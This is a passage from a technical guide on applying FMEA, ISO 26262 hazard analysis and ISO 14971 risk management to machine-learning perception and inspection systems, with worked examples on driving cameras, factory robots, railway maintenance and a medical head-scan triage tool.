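The sign-recognition worksheet has one row for a missing input, but a damaged camera usually still delivers an image. Ceccarelli and Secci carried out an FMEA of a front camera to find out what such images look like (*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, 2020). They divided the camera into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor, asked how each part could fail, and compared the result with published failures. Their list of failures has 26 entries, including a broken lens, ice, dead pixels, and an image processor that fails to remove the coloured fringes that lenses produce around objects.

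For each entry, they recorded whether the camera delivers an altered image or none at all. That effect becomes a cause in the worksheet for the network that receives the camera's images, where a row might read "drops on the lens cover part of the image, so the detector misses a car". Some entries, such as rain and heat, are already causes at the camera level.

Ceccarelli and Secci gave no risk ratings because they had no reference data on which to base credible ones. They measured effects instead. They reproduced the faults in software, in 130 versions of differing type and strength, and applied them to street scenes from KITTI. Six detectors then looked for cars in the altered images. Average precision, which takes account of both missed cars and false detections, changed as follows for three of them:

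| Fault | FastBox | ResNet50 | DSGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| Dirt (average of 36 versions) | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Broken lens (average of 16) | 83% | 82% | 89% |
| Rain (average of 5) | 71% | 67% | 87% |
| Rain (worst version) | 38% | 21% | 81% |
| Coloured fringes, weak | 23% | 56% | 58% |
| Coloured fringes, strong and blurred | 1% | 7% | 29% |

DSGN uses two cameras, and only one of them was faulty. The detectors were at most about five years old at the time, so these percentages are also out of date. A team can reuse the list of faults and the method, but has to measure its own detector.

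It would have been hard to guess that the fringes would do far more damage than dirt or scratches, because people can easily recognise a car with a purple edge. The fringes also made DSGN report cars in the wrong place. When it had to place the cars in space as well as find them in the image, its average precision fell from 71% to about 1%, even with the weaker fringes. A worksheet should therefore have one row for missed cars and another for misplaced cars.

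These results do not amount to severity ratings. The damage depends on the strength of the fault, which Ceccarelli and Secci chose without data on how strong such faults are in use. A fault that leaves the colours of the raw image unprocessed reduced several detectors to 0%, but this was partly an artefact, because the simulation also enlarged the image and some detectors could not process that size. Small differences also mean little, since a black line down the middle of the image raised one detector's score from 58% to 63%.

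### Driving with a faulty camera

A drop in average precision does not show whether the car would crash. Ceccarelli and Secci therefore put 17 of the faults into a driving simulator, where a trained network steered a car using only its front camera and its speed. They ran 150 drives with each fault and 150 with clean images, for a total of 2,700 drives over about 80 hours. A drive failed if the car hit something or ran out of time.

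There were 4 collisions in 150 drives with clean images, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with faint stripes across the image. Chance could easily explain these differences, since the 95% interval for 4 in 150 runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. A completely black image, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens gave the worst results.

The broken lens had lowered the detectors' performance by only a few percentage points on average, so a fault's effect on a detector can be a poor guide to its effect on driving. The comparison is rough because the simulator used only one version of the fault and its images were much smaller than KITTI's.

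Some drives succeeded even with a black image, because the car rolled straight ahead and nothing stood in its way. A team that rated severity by the share of completed drives would therefore underrate this fault. The ranking of the faults also depended on whether Ceccarelli and Secci counted collisions or completed drives. In a few cases, the car stopped for another vehicle and never started again, which is much less severe than a collision. Most collisions happened in turns, while the car usually avoided a vehicle directly ahead, so "broken lens" would need at least two rows, one for turns and one for straight roads.

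Ceccarelli and Secci published the software for producing the faulty images and listed countermeasures from the literature, such as heated lenses against ice and circuits that correct dead pixels, but did not change a vehicle. They found a remedy for almost every individual fault, though no coordinated approach to all of them. Their list also helps with the detection rating, because a black image is easy to recognise, whereas an image with fringes looks nearly normal and is harder for the car to detect as faulty.

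### The hazard analysis of April 2026

Car makers usually rate hazards of the whole vehicle before they analyse its parts. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points to a reason for doing so: a design FMEA does not cover effects on the vehicle's surroundings, and for a driverless vehicle it is hard to find a representative set of scenes in which to study them. ISO 26262 prescribes a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which begins with the driving situation. The team gives each hazardous event three ratings:

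- Severity (S0 to S3) rates the injuries, as in the braking example from MoSAFE.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) rates how often the vehicle is in the situation.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) rates how hard it is for the driver or other people to avoid the harm. C3 is the worst.

The ratings for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how strict development has to be. If none of the ratings is 0, their sum gives the same result as the standard's table: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is labelled QM and requires only ordinary quality management. A driverless car's failure to detect a pedestrian in town would typically be rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D.

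The difference from FMEA lies mainly in what the ratings leave out:

| | FMEA | HARA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A part or step and how it can fail | A malfunction of a vehicle function in a driving situation |
| Frequency | How often the cause arises | How often the vehicle is in the situation |
| Chance of avoiding harm | Whether a control catches the failure | Whether people can still prevent the accident |
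| Result | An order of work | A required level of rigour |

Exposure differs from occurrence, which rates how often a failure happens. A network that misses one pedestrian in ten gets the same ASIL as one that misses one in a million, because the ASIL is a requirement for the system rather than a measure of its performance.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied HARA to camera-based perception. They took five limitations of neural networks from the list by Sämann and colleagues and derived a hazard, the three ratings, an ASIL and a safety goal for each. Abridged, the table reads:

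| Limitation | Hazard | Controllability | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Car misses objects in unfamiliar conditions and collides | – | Detect objects reliably in unfamiliar scenes |
| Efficiency | Late result prevents timely braking or steering | C3 | Deliver results in time |
| Explainability | Developers cannot debug the model, which hides failures | C3 | Monitor and trace perception failures |
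| Plausibility | False obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | C2 | Check outputs for plausibility |
| Robustness | Attacker's input causes a misclassification | C3 | Withstand manipulated inputs |

In an FMEA, the entries in the first column would form part of the cause column. A team would split the hazard "misses objects in unfamiliar conditions" into several failure modes it can count, such as "misses a pedestrian in fog at dawn". Each would have an occurrence rating from tests and a detection rating for the monitor. The explainability row describes a weak detection control rather than a hazard, and Pavlitska and colleagues call this limitation "not directly hazardous".

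The rows also rest on different assumptions about the driver. Pavlitska and colleagues consider cars at Level 3, where a driver must take over on request, and at Level 4, where the car doesn't need one. The plausibility row gets C2 because the driver may regain control, while the robustness row gets C3 because a Level 4 car has no driver to take over. At Level 4, the plausibility row would also need C3, which would add 1 to the sum and usually raise the ASIL by one level.

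The table also has no obvious place for the broken lens that performed so badly in the camera study's simulator. Sämann and colleagues treat dust and insects on the lens as a robustness issue, but the hazard in the table's robustness row comes only from an attacker.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, but a network can overlook a pedestrian even when it works exactly as its developers trained it. That case falls under ISO 21448, the standard on which MoSAFE builds. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that a component labelled QM under ISO 26262 can still contribute to hazards under ISO 21448. A team should therefore not drop a component from its worksheet just because of its QM label in the HARA.

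Pavlitska and colleagues added a second table for attacks, in which they rated the impact and feasibility of each. They rated five of the nine threats as high risk, all of which exploit poor generalization or robustness. One is a sticker that makes the network see an empty road where there is a vehicle. They recommend countermeasures such as training on manipulated images, but did not build or test any. They state that the risk levels are their own judgement, made without incident data or a panel of experts.

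### Measured ratings and opinions

| | Gao and colleagues | Ceccarelli and Secci | Pavlitska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Traffic-sign recognition | Front camera | Perception networks |
| Source of the rows | Pairs of classes | Parts of the camera and published failures | List of network limitations |
| Severity | Opinion | No rating, but measured effects | Opinion |
| Frequency | Counted on test images | None | Opinion, on situations and attacks |
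| Detection or control | Left out | No rating | Opinion |
| Highest risk or worst effect | Level 2 confusions, such as 30 read as 80 | Coloured fringes for most detectors; black image, blur, noise, condensation and broken lens for driving | Poor generalization and robustness |
| Change | New voting weights | None to a vehicle; published fault software | Safety goals and proposed countermeasures |

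None of the three analyses measured both how often a failure happens and how much harm it does. Gao and colleagues counted the errors and guessed the harm, and Ceccarelli and Secci did nearly the opposite. The opinions in the 2026 assessment are a reasonable basis for setting goals early on, when there may be no network to test, but they should not be used to decide which of two existing networks is safer.

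A team could combine the first two methods by counting the confusions on test images, weighting them by how common each sign is on its own roads, and then feeding each confusion into a driving simulator to see what the car does. Running 150 drives for each of 1,806 pairs would take about 8,000 hours of simulated driving. But EfficientNetB0 made only about 118 errors on the evaluation images, so at most about 118 pairs occurred, and testing those would take about 520 hours. The team would still have to judge the severity of the remaining pairs itself, and by the rule of three it could not assume that they never happen.

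## Worked examples: industrial inspection, maintenance and robotics

A learned component is in some ways easier to analyse in a factory than on a road. The camera stays in one place and views a few known kinds of part, the plant counts what it makes, and a later test may catch what the camera misses. But companies rarely publish complete worksheets. One of the few with ratings covers a detector for people near robots. Most other publications on inspection models and trains give causes, test results or safety requirements, but no rated worksheet rows.

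### A person detector in a factory

Vyhmeister and Castane (2024), in *TAI-PRM*, build FMEA into a wider procedure for managing the risks of AI in manufacturing. The name stands for "trustworthy AI project risk management". They divide the sources of failure into five groups, which they call drivers:

- physical: power supplies, cables, lenses and sensors
- social: the values and biases of the people involved
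- data: bias, quality, quantity and security
- interface: missing instructions, or misuse by the user
- algorithm: the way the software solves its task

They also sort failures into 11 families: robustness, safety, data governance, transparency, accountability, human oversight, privacy, bias, users' values, societal well-being and environmental well-being. They list more than 130 failure modes, each with a driver and a family. In a worksheet, the driver helps to fill in the cause column, and the family shows which requirement the failure violates.

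Vyhmeister and Castane developed the framework in ASSISTANT, a European project with five academic and seven industrial partners. Their worked case is a component that detects human bodies and predicts what a worker will do next. They analysed only its perception function:

| Family | Failure mode | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Poor representation of human traits | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
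| Robustness | Disruptive traits | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Robustness | Improper software use | 3 | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| Robustness | Interface handling | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Transparency | Lack of explainable protocols | 5 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| Transparency | Lack of documentation | 10 | 4 | 5 | 200 |
| Safety | Lack of contingency plan | 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The ratings are expert opinion, because the component was at an early stage and had no failure records.

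Missing documentation has the highest RPN. The first row, about training images that lack features such as accessories that make people harder to recognise, has a severity of only 5. If a robot can hit a worker whom the detector has missed, a severity of 10 would be more usual. That would raise the row's RPN to 160, still below that of the documentation row. Most of the entries also describe causes or missing controls rather than failure modes. A more useful version of the first row might read, "few training images show workers in face shields, so the detector misses a worker wearing one and the robot does not slow down".

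### How the total hid the rows

To decide what to do, Vyhmeister and Castane averaged the RPNs within each family and added up the averages:

57.5 + 150 + 50 = 257.5

They compared this total with limits that depend on the component's risk class under the European Union's AI Act. For a component with "limited" risk, a total of up to 400 is tolerable, so they recommended no changes. They report no later test of the detector.

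The outcome depended on the risk class. Vyhmeister and Castane classed perception as limited risk, but they classed the same component's interaction with robots as high risk, where the limit is 200. Under that limit, a total of 257.5 would have required treatment. Failing to detect a person presumably causes harm through that interaction, so the stricter limit seems right for the detector too.

The averaging is another weakness. If the first row had an RPN of 600, the robustness average would be 187.5 and the total 387.5, which is still tolerable. A team could also lower the total by adding a harmless row to a family. Vyhmeister and Castane also checked the individual RPNs against the limits, and a team that borrows their method should give that check priority over the total.

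Schmitt and colleagues' humanoid robot, the other robot example, concerns the development process.

### What a second inspection changes

On a production line, the consequences of an error depend on what happens to the part next. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) compares two layouts. If a second inspection follows, it can catch defective parts that the model accepted, while a false alarm wastes a sound part, so the plant may want to reduce false alarms first. If accepted parts leave the system directly, missed defects matter more. In a third layout, a worker rechecks only the parts that the model rejects, and so can recover sound parts but can't catch missed defects. The worksheet should therefore state which parts get a second inspection.

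One product can need both kinds of row. *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* (2021) describes exhaust systems from the supplier Faurecia. A leak test checks the welds, but four welds are outside its reach, so a visual inspection model has to check those. If the same model also inspected the other welds, the rows might look like this, with invented ratings:

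| Failure mode | Later control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts a defective weld that the leak test covers | Leak test | 7 | 4 | 2 | 56 |
| Model accepts a defective weld among the other four | None | 7 | 4 | 10 | 280 |

The detection rating of 2 would need evidence from welds the model had wrongly accepted, for the same reason as with the pressure test on the castings.

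### Counting errors in production

Some occurrence ratings are easy to assign because production volumes are known. For example, one public data set from a Bosch production line contains 1,183,747 examples, of which 0.6% (about 7,100) are anomalous. Occurrence is harder to rate for events such as a child running into the road, because car makers have no comparable count of them.

*DVQI* (2023) reports results from actual use of a system that checks the placement of electronic components. The system inspected 5.7 million components during the evaluation, with a false-alarm rate of 0.11%, compared with 1.72% in internal tests. At that volume, the two rates correspond to roughly 6,300 and 98,000 false alarms. The developers attribute the lower rate to continuous learning from human corrections. But a higher alarm threshold would also have lowered it, so the miss rate should be reported too.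 Missed defects are harder to count than false alarms because the plant has to retest parts that the model accepted, not just check the ones it rejected.

The system also broke down once every 356 hours on average and was available 99.6% of the time, so breakdowns lasted about 1.4 hours on average. Breakdowns belong in a separate row ("no output"), which the team can rate as it would for any machine, because everyone notices when the inspection stops.

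Even the count of false alarms depends on the labels. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) describes a model that inspects sensor coatings. Most of the model's apparent false alarms were faint but real defects that human inspectors had overlooked. The action in the FMEA row for false alarms is therefore to correct the labels and the inspection rules, because raising the detection threshold would make the model miss real defects.

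The model missed 6 of 96 defective samples, or 6% (95% interval 2% to 13%). The misses were mainly due to heat damage that barely changed the coating's appearance and defects near the edge, where image processing can interfere. These two causes need separate rows in the FMEA because better processing could help at the edge but would not make faint damage visible. The 6% excludes any defect that both the inspectors and the model overlooked.

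*Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) derives a limit on the share of wrong labels, beyond which its inspection method becomes less effective. A plant using this method could put the limit in the worksheet as a pass criterion for the labelling step.

### Slow changes on the line

A model can still perform badly on site when its surroundings are controlled. *Trimming the Risk* (2024) describes two inspection tasks with a single camera above the product: checking the print on wooden ice-lolly sticks and checking glass bottles in boxes. Both models performed badly on some of the images from on-site testing. For the sticks, the researchers collected 356 images from a period when performance dropped severely.

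Later changes can be more gradual, as tools wear, lamps fade and new suppliers deliver material with a different surface. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) illustrates how the surface of used parts can affect inspection. In one case, the network mistook irregularities on a slightly worn but acceptable cast part for a defect. In another, it may have failed to recognise signs of wear or damage. The study calls these failure modes, but in a worksheet they are causes, the first of rejecting a sound part and the second of accepting a defective one.

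No single check finds all these changes:

| Change | Known defective parts, shown to the camera every week | Share of parts that the model rejects | Retest of accepted parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp fades | Reveals it | May rise or fall | Reveals missed defects slowly |
| Worn tool causes a new kind of defect | Does not reveal it | Rises only if the model recognises the defect | Reveals missed defects slowly |
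| New supplier's metal is rougher | Does not reveal it | Probably rises if the model takes roughness for a defect | Reveals missed defects slowly |

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 exhausts a day, each with four welds that only the model checks. If 0.5% of these 4,000 welds are defective and the model misses 5% of them, one defective weld gets through each day. A worker who retests 200 accepted welds a day would find one about every 20 days. If the miss rate doubled, the worker would find one about every 10 days, and it would take months to be sure of the difference. (All these figures are invented.)

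With 100 known defective welds, the same deterioration would show up within a week, as 10 misses instead of 5. The count varies little by chance because the welds are the same every time. But these welds come from the old tool and the old supplier, so they test only the camera, the lighting and the model.

Vyhmeister and Castane want teams to repeat the analysis after certain events, including a change in the data source or the surroundings. A new supplier is such an event, but a tool wears a little with every part, so no single event prompts a review. The worksheet should therefore also set a review after a fixed number of parts.

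### Predictive maintenance

A predictive-maintenance model warns that equipment is about to fail. It can make two errors. It can give no warning before a failure, or it can give a false warning that sends a crew to equipment that is fine. Public FMEAs that include ratings for such models are hard to find.

*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, a survey of 2026, finds measures based on accuracy insufficient for safety-critical uses and proposes including the costs of errors. If 1 machine in 100 is about to fail, a model that never gives a warning is right 99% of the time. A better rule is to send a crew if

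p · L > c

where p is the probability that the equipment will fail before the next routine visit, L is the loss that an early repair would prevent, and c is the cost of the extra visit. If a visit costs €400 and a breakdown €20,000, the plant should send a crew whenever p exceeds 400 / 20,000 = 2%. At that limit, 49 of 50 visits find nothing wrong, and the rule is still correct.

The RPN can rank these two errors badly. In a year with 300 needless visits and 3 missed breakdowns, the visits cost €120,000 and the breakdowns €60,000, but the visits have a low severity rating, so they may rank well down the list. Where a breakdown could injure someone, the team should set a limit on missed warnings before it considers costs.

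How much a missed warning matters also depends on whether the old maintenance continues. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) presents a model for track circuits, which detect whether a train is on a section of line. The model uses signals that the circuits already produce to sort early signs of trouble into 10 kinds of failure, and it does not interfere with the equipment. As long as the railway keeps up its routine inspections, a missed warning leaves it no worse off than before. If it inspects less often because it trusts the model, it removes checks that could catch what the model misses, and the D rating for missed warnings has to rise even though the model is the same.

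### Replacing the inspector

Deutsche Bahn's ARGO project aims to automate part of such an inspection. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes a robot with five cameras that photographs the underside of high-speed trains. A model that has learned what normal parts look like would then give each image an anomaly score, which should be high for defects such as a torn cable. The developers prefer this approach because most inspection images show no defects.

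The analysis starts with a hazard log instead of an FMEA worksheet. Experts list hazards from technical, operational and organisational failures and rate the risk of each. If a risk is unacceptable and AI contributes to it, they assign the hazard to one of 12 clusters, such as image quality, labelling or monitoring, and derive safety requirements from there. Several of these requirements would fit in the control column:

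- Labellers can choose "uncertain", so that nobody has to force a doubtful case into "defective" or "sound".
- The team measures how often labellers agree, and revises the labelling guide if they agree too rarely.
- The team creates artificial images of damage by different methods for training and for testing. Otherwise the model might pass the test by recognising the method.

Walter and Hegemann publish no ratings, and the full set of requirements had not yet been published when they wrote. The robot was then a prototype, and a more automated version was in development.

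Walter and Hegemann plan to check performance with a shadow experiment, in which the robot and a worker inspect the same trains at the same time. Under a principle from railway safety standards, the new system must be at least as safe as the old one. They leave open whether a defect that only the robot finds can make up for one that only the worker finds.

Suppose the worker and the robot both find the same 81 defects, and each finds 9 that the other misses. A standard estimate of how many both missed is 9 × 9 / 81 = 1, which means that each missed 10 of 100. Although these totals are equal, the railway would be less safe with the robot if its misses include four torn brake cables and the worker's are all scratched covers. Separate FMEA rows for brake cables and covers would prevent finding more scratched covers from offsetting missed brake cables. The estimate also assumes that the two miss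 defects independently, so it is too low if dirt hides the same cracks from both.

### Trains that look for obstacles

Trains follow the same route every day, so their surroundings are more predictable than those of road vehicles, but the same weaknesses recur. A detector that fails at only one of 500 places along a line performs well on average but fails on every trip. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that average performance can hide rare situations that a system consistently handles badly. They also observe that railway safety analysis still reflects the failure modes of existing technology.

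The German project safe.trAIn developed a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. For the safety analysis, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) proposes fault trees that also include weaknesses in components that are working as designed. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, add a list of AI safety concerns, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. The team breaks each concern into testable requirements, often with a threshold, and must show that all of them are met.

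Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for many concerns. But the project could not show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real data or with unreliability in rare cases, and it did not work on the concern about uncertainty. Unlike an RPN, the list does not rank problems by priority. Its advantage over the total in the ASSISTANT case is that good results elsewhere cannot cancel out an open concern.

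SAFEXPLAIN, a European project that ended in September 2025, also has a railway case. AIoDP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes its model, which detects people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the train doors. These two tasks need separate rows because a door can reopen in about a second, but a train needs a long distance to stop. insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes how the project's demonstration software surrounds the model with supervision and diagnostic components, so that AI influences a decision without making it alone. That design belongs in the control column. For the cause column, a team could start from the project's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (exida Development, 2025).

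Railways can also rely on older safeguards. Foreste and Viacava (2025), in *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions*, analysed three modules of an automatic train operation system, while another team covered perception. They took into account existing safeguards, such as automatic train protection, which stops a train from going too fast whatever the driving module does, and assumed that these were fully independent of the new modules. Even so, they could not confirm that the lowest safety level, which the designers had assumed for the driving module, was sufficient.

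An earlier project had already identified safety problems with the driving module. According to Foreste and Viacava, the project's safety experts did little more than give the designers a list of hazards, and the designers followed up only some of them. Some of the gaps remained in the next major version of the specification. An FMEA worksheet has columns for a responsible person, a deadline and new ratings to prevent this, but they work only if the designers help fill them in.

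## Risk analysis of machine-learning medical devices under ISO 14971

The train designers followed up only some of the hazards on their list. Makers of medical devices are less free to do that, because ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), requires them to document how they dealt with every hazard they identified. The standard mainly concerns manufacturers, but clinics can also analyse their own workflows, as Mercolli, Rominger and Shi did in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024).

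ISO 14971 does not require FMEA, which is one of several optional techniques in its companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971. *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023) reproduces the text of ISO/TR 24971 unchanged.

### From hazard to harm

The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The analysis follows a chain with four links:

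- A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as electricity.
- A sequence of events brings people into contact with the hazard.
- A hazardous situation is the exposure of people, property or the environment to the hazard.
- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. The probability of harm is therefore

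P = P1 × P2

TR 24971 uses the example of a wire inside a medical device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.10), and the user turns the device on (0.10) and then removes the cover (0.10). The probability that the user is exposed to the live wire is therefore P1 = 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.00001. The probability that this exposure causes harm, P2, is 0.10 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death, so the probability of death is 1 in 100 million. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the events are independent.

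ISO 14971 does not require splitting the probability of harm into P1 and P2. In *Probability of Occurrence*, an online exchange between Bills and O'Leary (2023), O'Leary argues that nobody should ever use P1 and P2, because the concept is "pedagogical and not practical". For a diagnostic model the split is practical, because developers can measure how often the model is wrong, but only clinicians can estimate what a wrong answer does to a patient.

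### A tool that puts urgent head scans first

In this invented example, a group of hospitals performs 10,000 head scans a year, and radiologists read every one. A machine-learning model checks the scans for bleeding in the brain and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologists' list. It misses 30 of the 500 scans that show a bleed.

| Link in the chain | Head-scan tool |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Wrong result: the tool does not flag a scan with a bleed |
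| Sequence of events | The scan stays in the ordinary queue, behind less urgent ones |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with an untreated bleed waits for the radiologist |
| Harm | Permanent brain damage or death |

P1 is 30 / 10,000 = 0.3% per scan. If the delay causes serious harm in 5% of these cases, P = 0.003 × 0.05 = 0.00015, or 1.5 patients a year.

P2 is the less certain of the two figures. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 4% to 8.5%, or 20 to 42 misses a year. But if the clinicians could say only that P2 lay between 1% and 20%, the number of patients harmed could be from 0.3 to 6 a year. TR 24971 allows a team to set an unknown probability to 1, which would give 30 patients harmed a year. That is useful when even the worst case is negligible, but here the team would still need a clinical estimate.

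As with the castings, the probability rating depends on the denominator. On an example scale in TR 24971, 1.5 in 10,000 scans counts as "probable", while 1.5 in 500 patients with a bleed counts as "frequent".

A single hazardous situation can lead to several harms. According to van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, the team should assess each harm as a separate risk, not only the worst one, because a milder harm may be much more common. If the 5% were made up of 1% who died and 4% who were permanently impaired, and another 20% of the patients recovered more slowly, there would be 0.3 deaths, 1.2 permanent impairments and 6 slower recoveries a year.

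According to TR 24971, probability is harder to estimate for systematic faults, which produce a failure whenever certain inputs occur. One of its examples is a hepatitis test that does not detect some variants of the virus. When nobody can estimate the probability, the team has to judge the risk by severity alone. A learned model's errors are systematic in this sense, but the team can count them, as it did for the castings. It has no test that would show how often to expect a software bug that stops the tool from sending flags.

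### What an FMEA leaves out

An FMEA starts from failures, but ISO 14971 also covers harm from a device that works as intended. For example, a defibrillator gives electric shocks in normal operation.

The head-scan tool can do harm in this way too. Suppose it also flags 950 of the 9,500 scans without a bleed, so that 1,420 scans a year go to the top of the list. Without the tool, a scan waits 60 minutes on average. With it, flagged scans wait 10 minutes. The radiologists still read the same scans at the same pace, so the average over all scans stays at 60 minutes, and the wait w for the others follows from

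0.142 × 10 + 0.858 × w = 60, so w ≈ 68 minutes

A patient with a tumour pressing on the brain, but no bleed, now waits eight minutes longer. The tool was right not to flag the scan, so an FMEA of the model has no row for this delay.

Detection is the other mismatch, because the standard's definition of risk contains no D. In TR 24971, detectability counts only as far as it enables preventive measures. A team can include it by reducing P1:

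P1 = miss rate per scan × (1 − share of misses caught in time)

If nurses notice that 10 of the 30 patients are getting worse and call a radiologist in time, P1 falls to 0.3% × (1 − 10/30) = 0.2%. If they notice only after the damage is done, P1 stays at 0.3%, although an FMEA team might still lower the detection (D) rating.

*Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* (Ranjith, 2026) nevertheless presents severity, occurrence and detection scores as risk estimation under ISO 14971. Ranjith also derives occurrence from accuracy, treating 94% accuracy as a failure rate of about 6%. The head-scan tool has an accuracy of 90.2%, so its failure rate would be 9.8%. That figure would combine 30 misses with 950 false alarms, which need separate rows in the FMEA.

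### What would have happened without the tool

The 1.5 patients a year are not all victims of the tool, because some would have waited anyway. How many depends on how the hospitals sorted their scans before. Suppose the doctors who order the scans can mark them as urgent, and do so for 400 of the 500 bleeds:

| Which scans go first | Bleeds left in the ordinary queue | Patients seriously harmed, at 5% |
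|---|---|---|
| None (order of arrival) | 500 | 25 |
| Those marked by doctors | 100 | 5 |
| Those flagged by the tool | 30 | 1.5 |
| Those marked or flagged | 6 | 0.3 |

The last row assumes that doctors and the tool miss bleeds independently. It is probably too low, since both can miss a small bleed with mild symptoms. The table also leaves out the slight increase in the ordinary wait when the tool is used.

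The tool spares 23.5 patients a year compared with reading scans in order of arrival, but only 3.5 compared with using the doctors' marks. If the doctors stop marking scans because they rely on the tool, 30 bleeds stay in the queue instead of 6. A manufacturer that compares its tool only with order of arrival will overlook this increase.

If an individual risk exceeds the limits in the risk management plan, TR 24971 allows a benefit–risk analysis only if further risk control is not practicable. The team also has to check whether an alternative, such as a competing tool that misses 15 bleeds, offers the same benefit with less risk. Savings on staff do not count as a benefit.

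### What the machine-learning guidance adds

ISO/TS 24971-2 explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. ISO (2026) published it on 16 June 2026. In the final draft, ISO credits an earlier American guide, AAMI TIR34971 from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, as valuable input. A team that worked from the AAMI guide can keep its risk file, because ISO/TS 24971-2 adds no requirements to ISO 14971. ISO/TS 24971-2 does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, but their makers still have to follow ISO 14971.

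Much of the added guidance concerns data. The team should include people who know what the data mean in clinical practice, as well as specialists in machine learning, computer systems, software validation and usability. ISO advises the team to set the device's acceptance criteria during concept development, the first stage of the work, because test results could otherwise influence them. For example, a team that has already found 30 misses in 500 cases may consider a limit of 35 reasonable. These criteria are separate from the limits on acceptable risk, so a model can pass its accuracy test and still pose too much risk.

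The guidance defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of some objects, people or groups compared with others. Suppose 2,000 of the scans come from a rural hospital with an older scanner:

| | Main hospital | Rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a year | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Bleeds | 400 | 100 |
| Missed bleeds | 12 (3%) | 18 (18%) |
| P1 per scan | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| Probability of serious harm per scan | 0.0075% | 0.045% |

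On the scale in TR 24971, harm is "occasional" at the main hospital and "probable" at the rural one. The two probabilities differ sixfold, so the risk file needs a separate estimate for each hospital, not just the 0.015% average.

BSI lists model drift, retraining and continuous learning among the topics of the British edition. Drift is easier to notice here than on the casting line, because a radiologist reads every scan and usually finds the missed bleeds within hours. Ranjith recommends investigating any sustained 5% drop in accuracy, sensitivity (the share of bleeds that the tool flags) or similar measures, but tracking accuracy alone could miss a serious failure. If the tool began to miss all 500 bleeds, its accuracy would fall only 4.7 percentage points, from 90.2% to 85.5%, while its sensitivity would fall from 94% to zero. Smaller changes take time to confirm. With about 42 bleeds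 a month, doubling the miss rate would raise the expected number of misses from 2.5 to five, but an unchanged tool would also miss five or more in about one month in ten.

Over-reliance can cause more harm than delay. On a busy night, a doctor might take a missing flag to mean "no bleed" and send the patient home before the radiologist has read the scan. ISO 14971 treats such predictable behaviour as reasonably foreseeable misuse, and P2 would be far higher than 5%. The standard's order of preference for controls is safe design, then protective measures, then information for users, such as a warning in the manual. The manufacturer could therefore leave "no bleed" off the screen, or have the hospital software block discharge until a radiologist has signed the report.

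### FDA guidance in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI-enabled device software throughout its life. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the 67-page draft, which covers topics such as user interfaces, risks and data. In early 2026, the final version was still on the B-list, FDA's lower-priority list of planned guidance. Manufacturers should check whether FDA has since issued the final version and, if not, cite the document as a draft.

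A predetermined change control plan describes which changes the manufacturer will make to a device and how it will assess them. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) dates the first final version of FDA's guidance on these plans to 4 December 2024, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the August 2025 version. As Knobbe Martens point out, FDA guidance is not legally binding.

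For the head-scan tool, the plan might cover retraining with more scans from the rural hospital, provided that the new model misses at most 10 of 200 new bleeds from each hospital. It would not cover a version that also detects skull fractures, which would need a new risk analysis. For each planned change, the team should list the risk file entries it has to revise.

### From the worksheet to the risk file

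The risk management file holds the records of the whole process, or references to them. The FMEA supplies part of the content:

| FMEA column | Use in the risk file |
|---|---|
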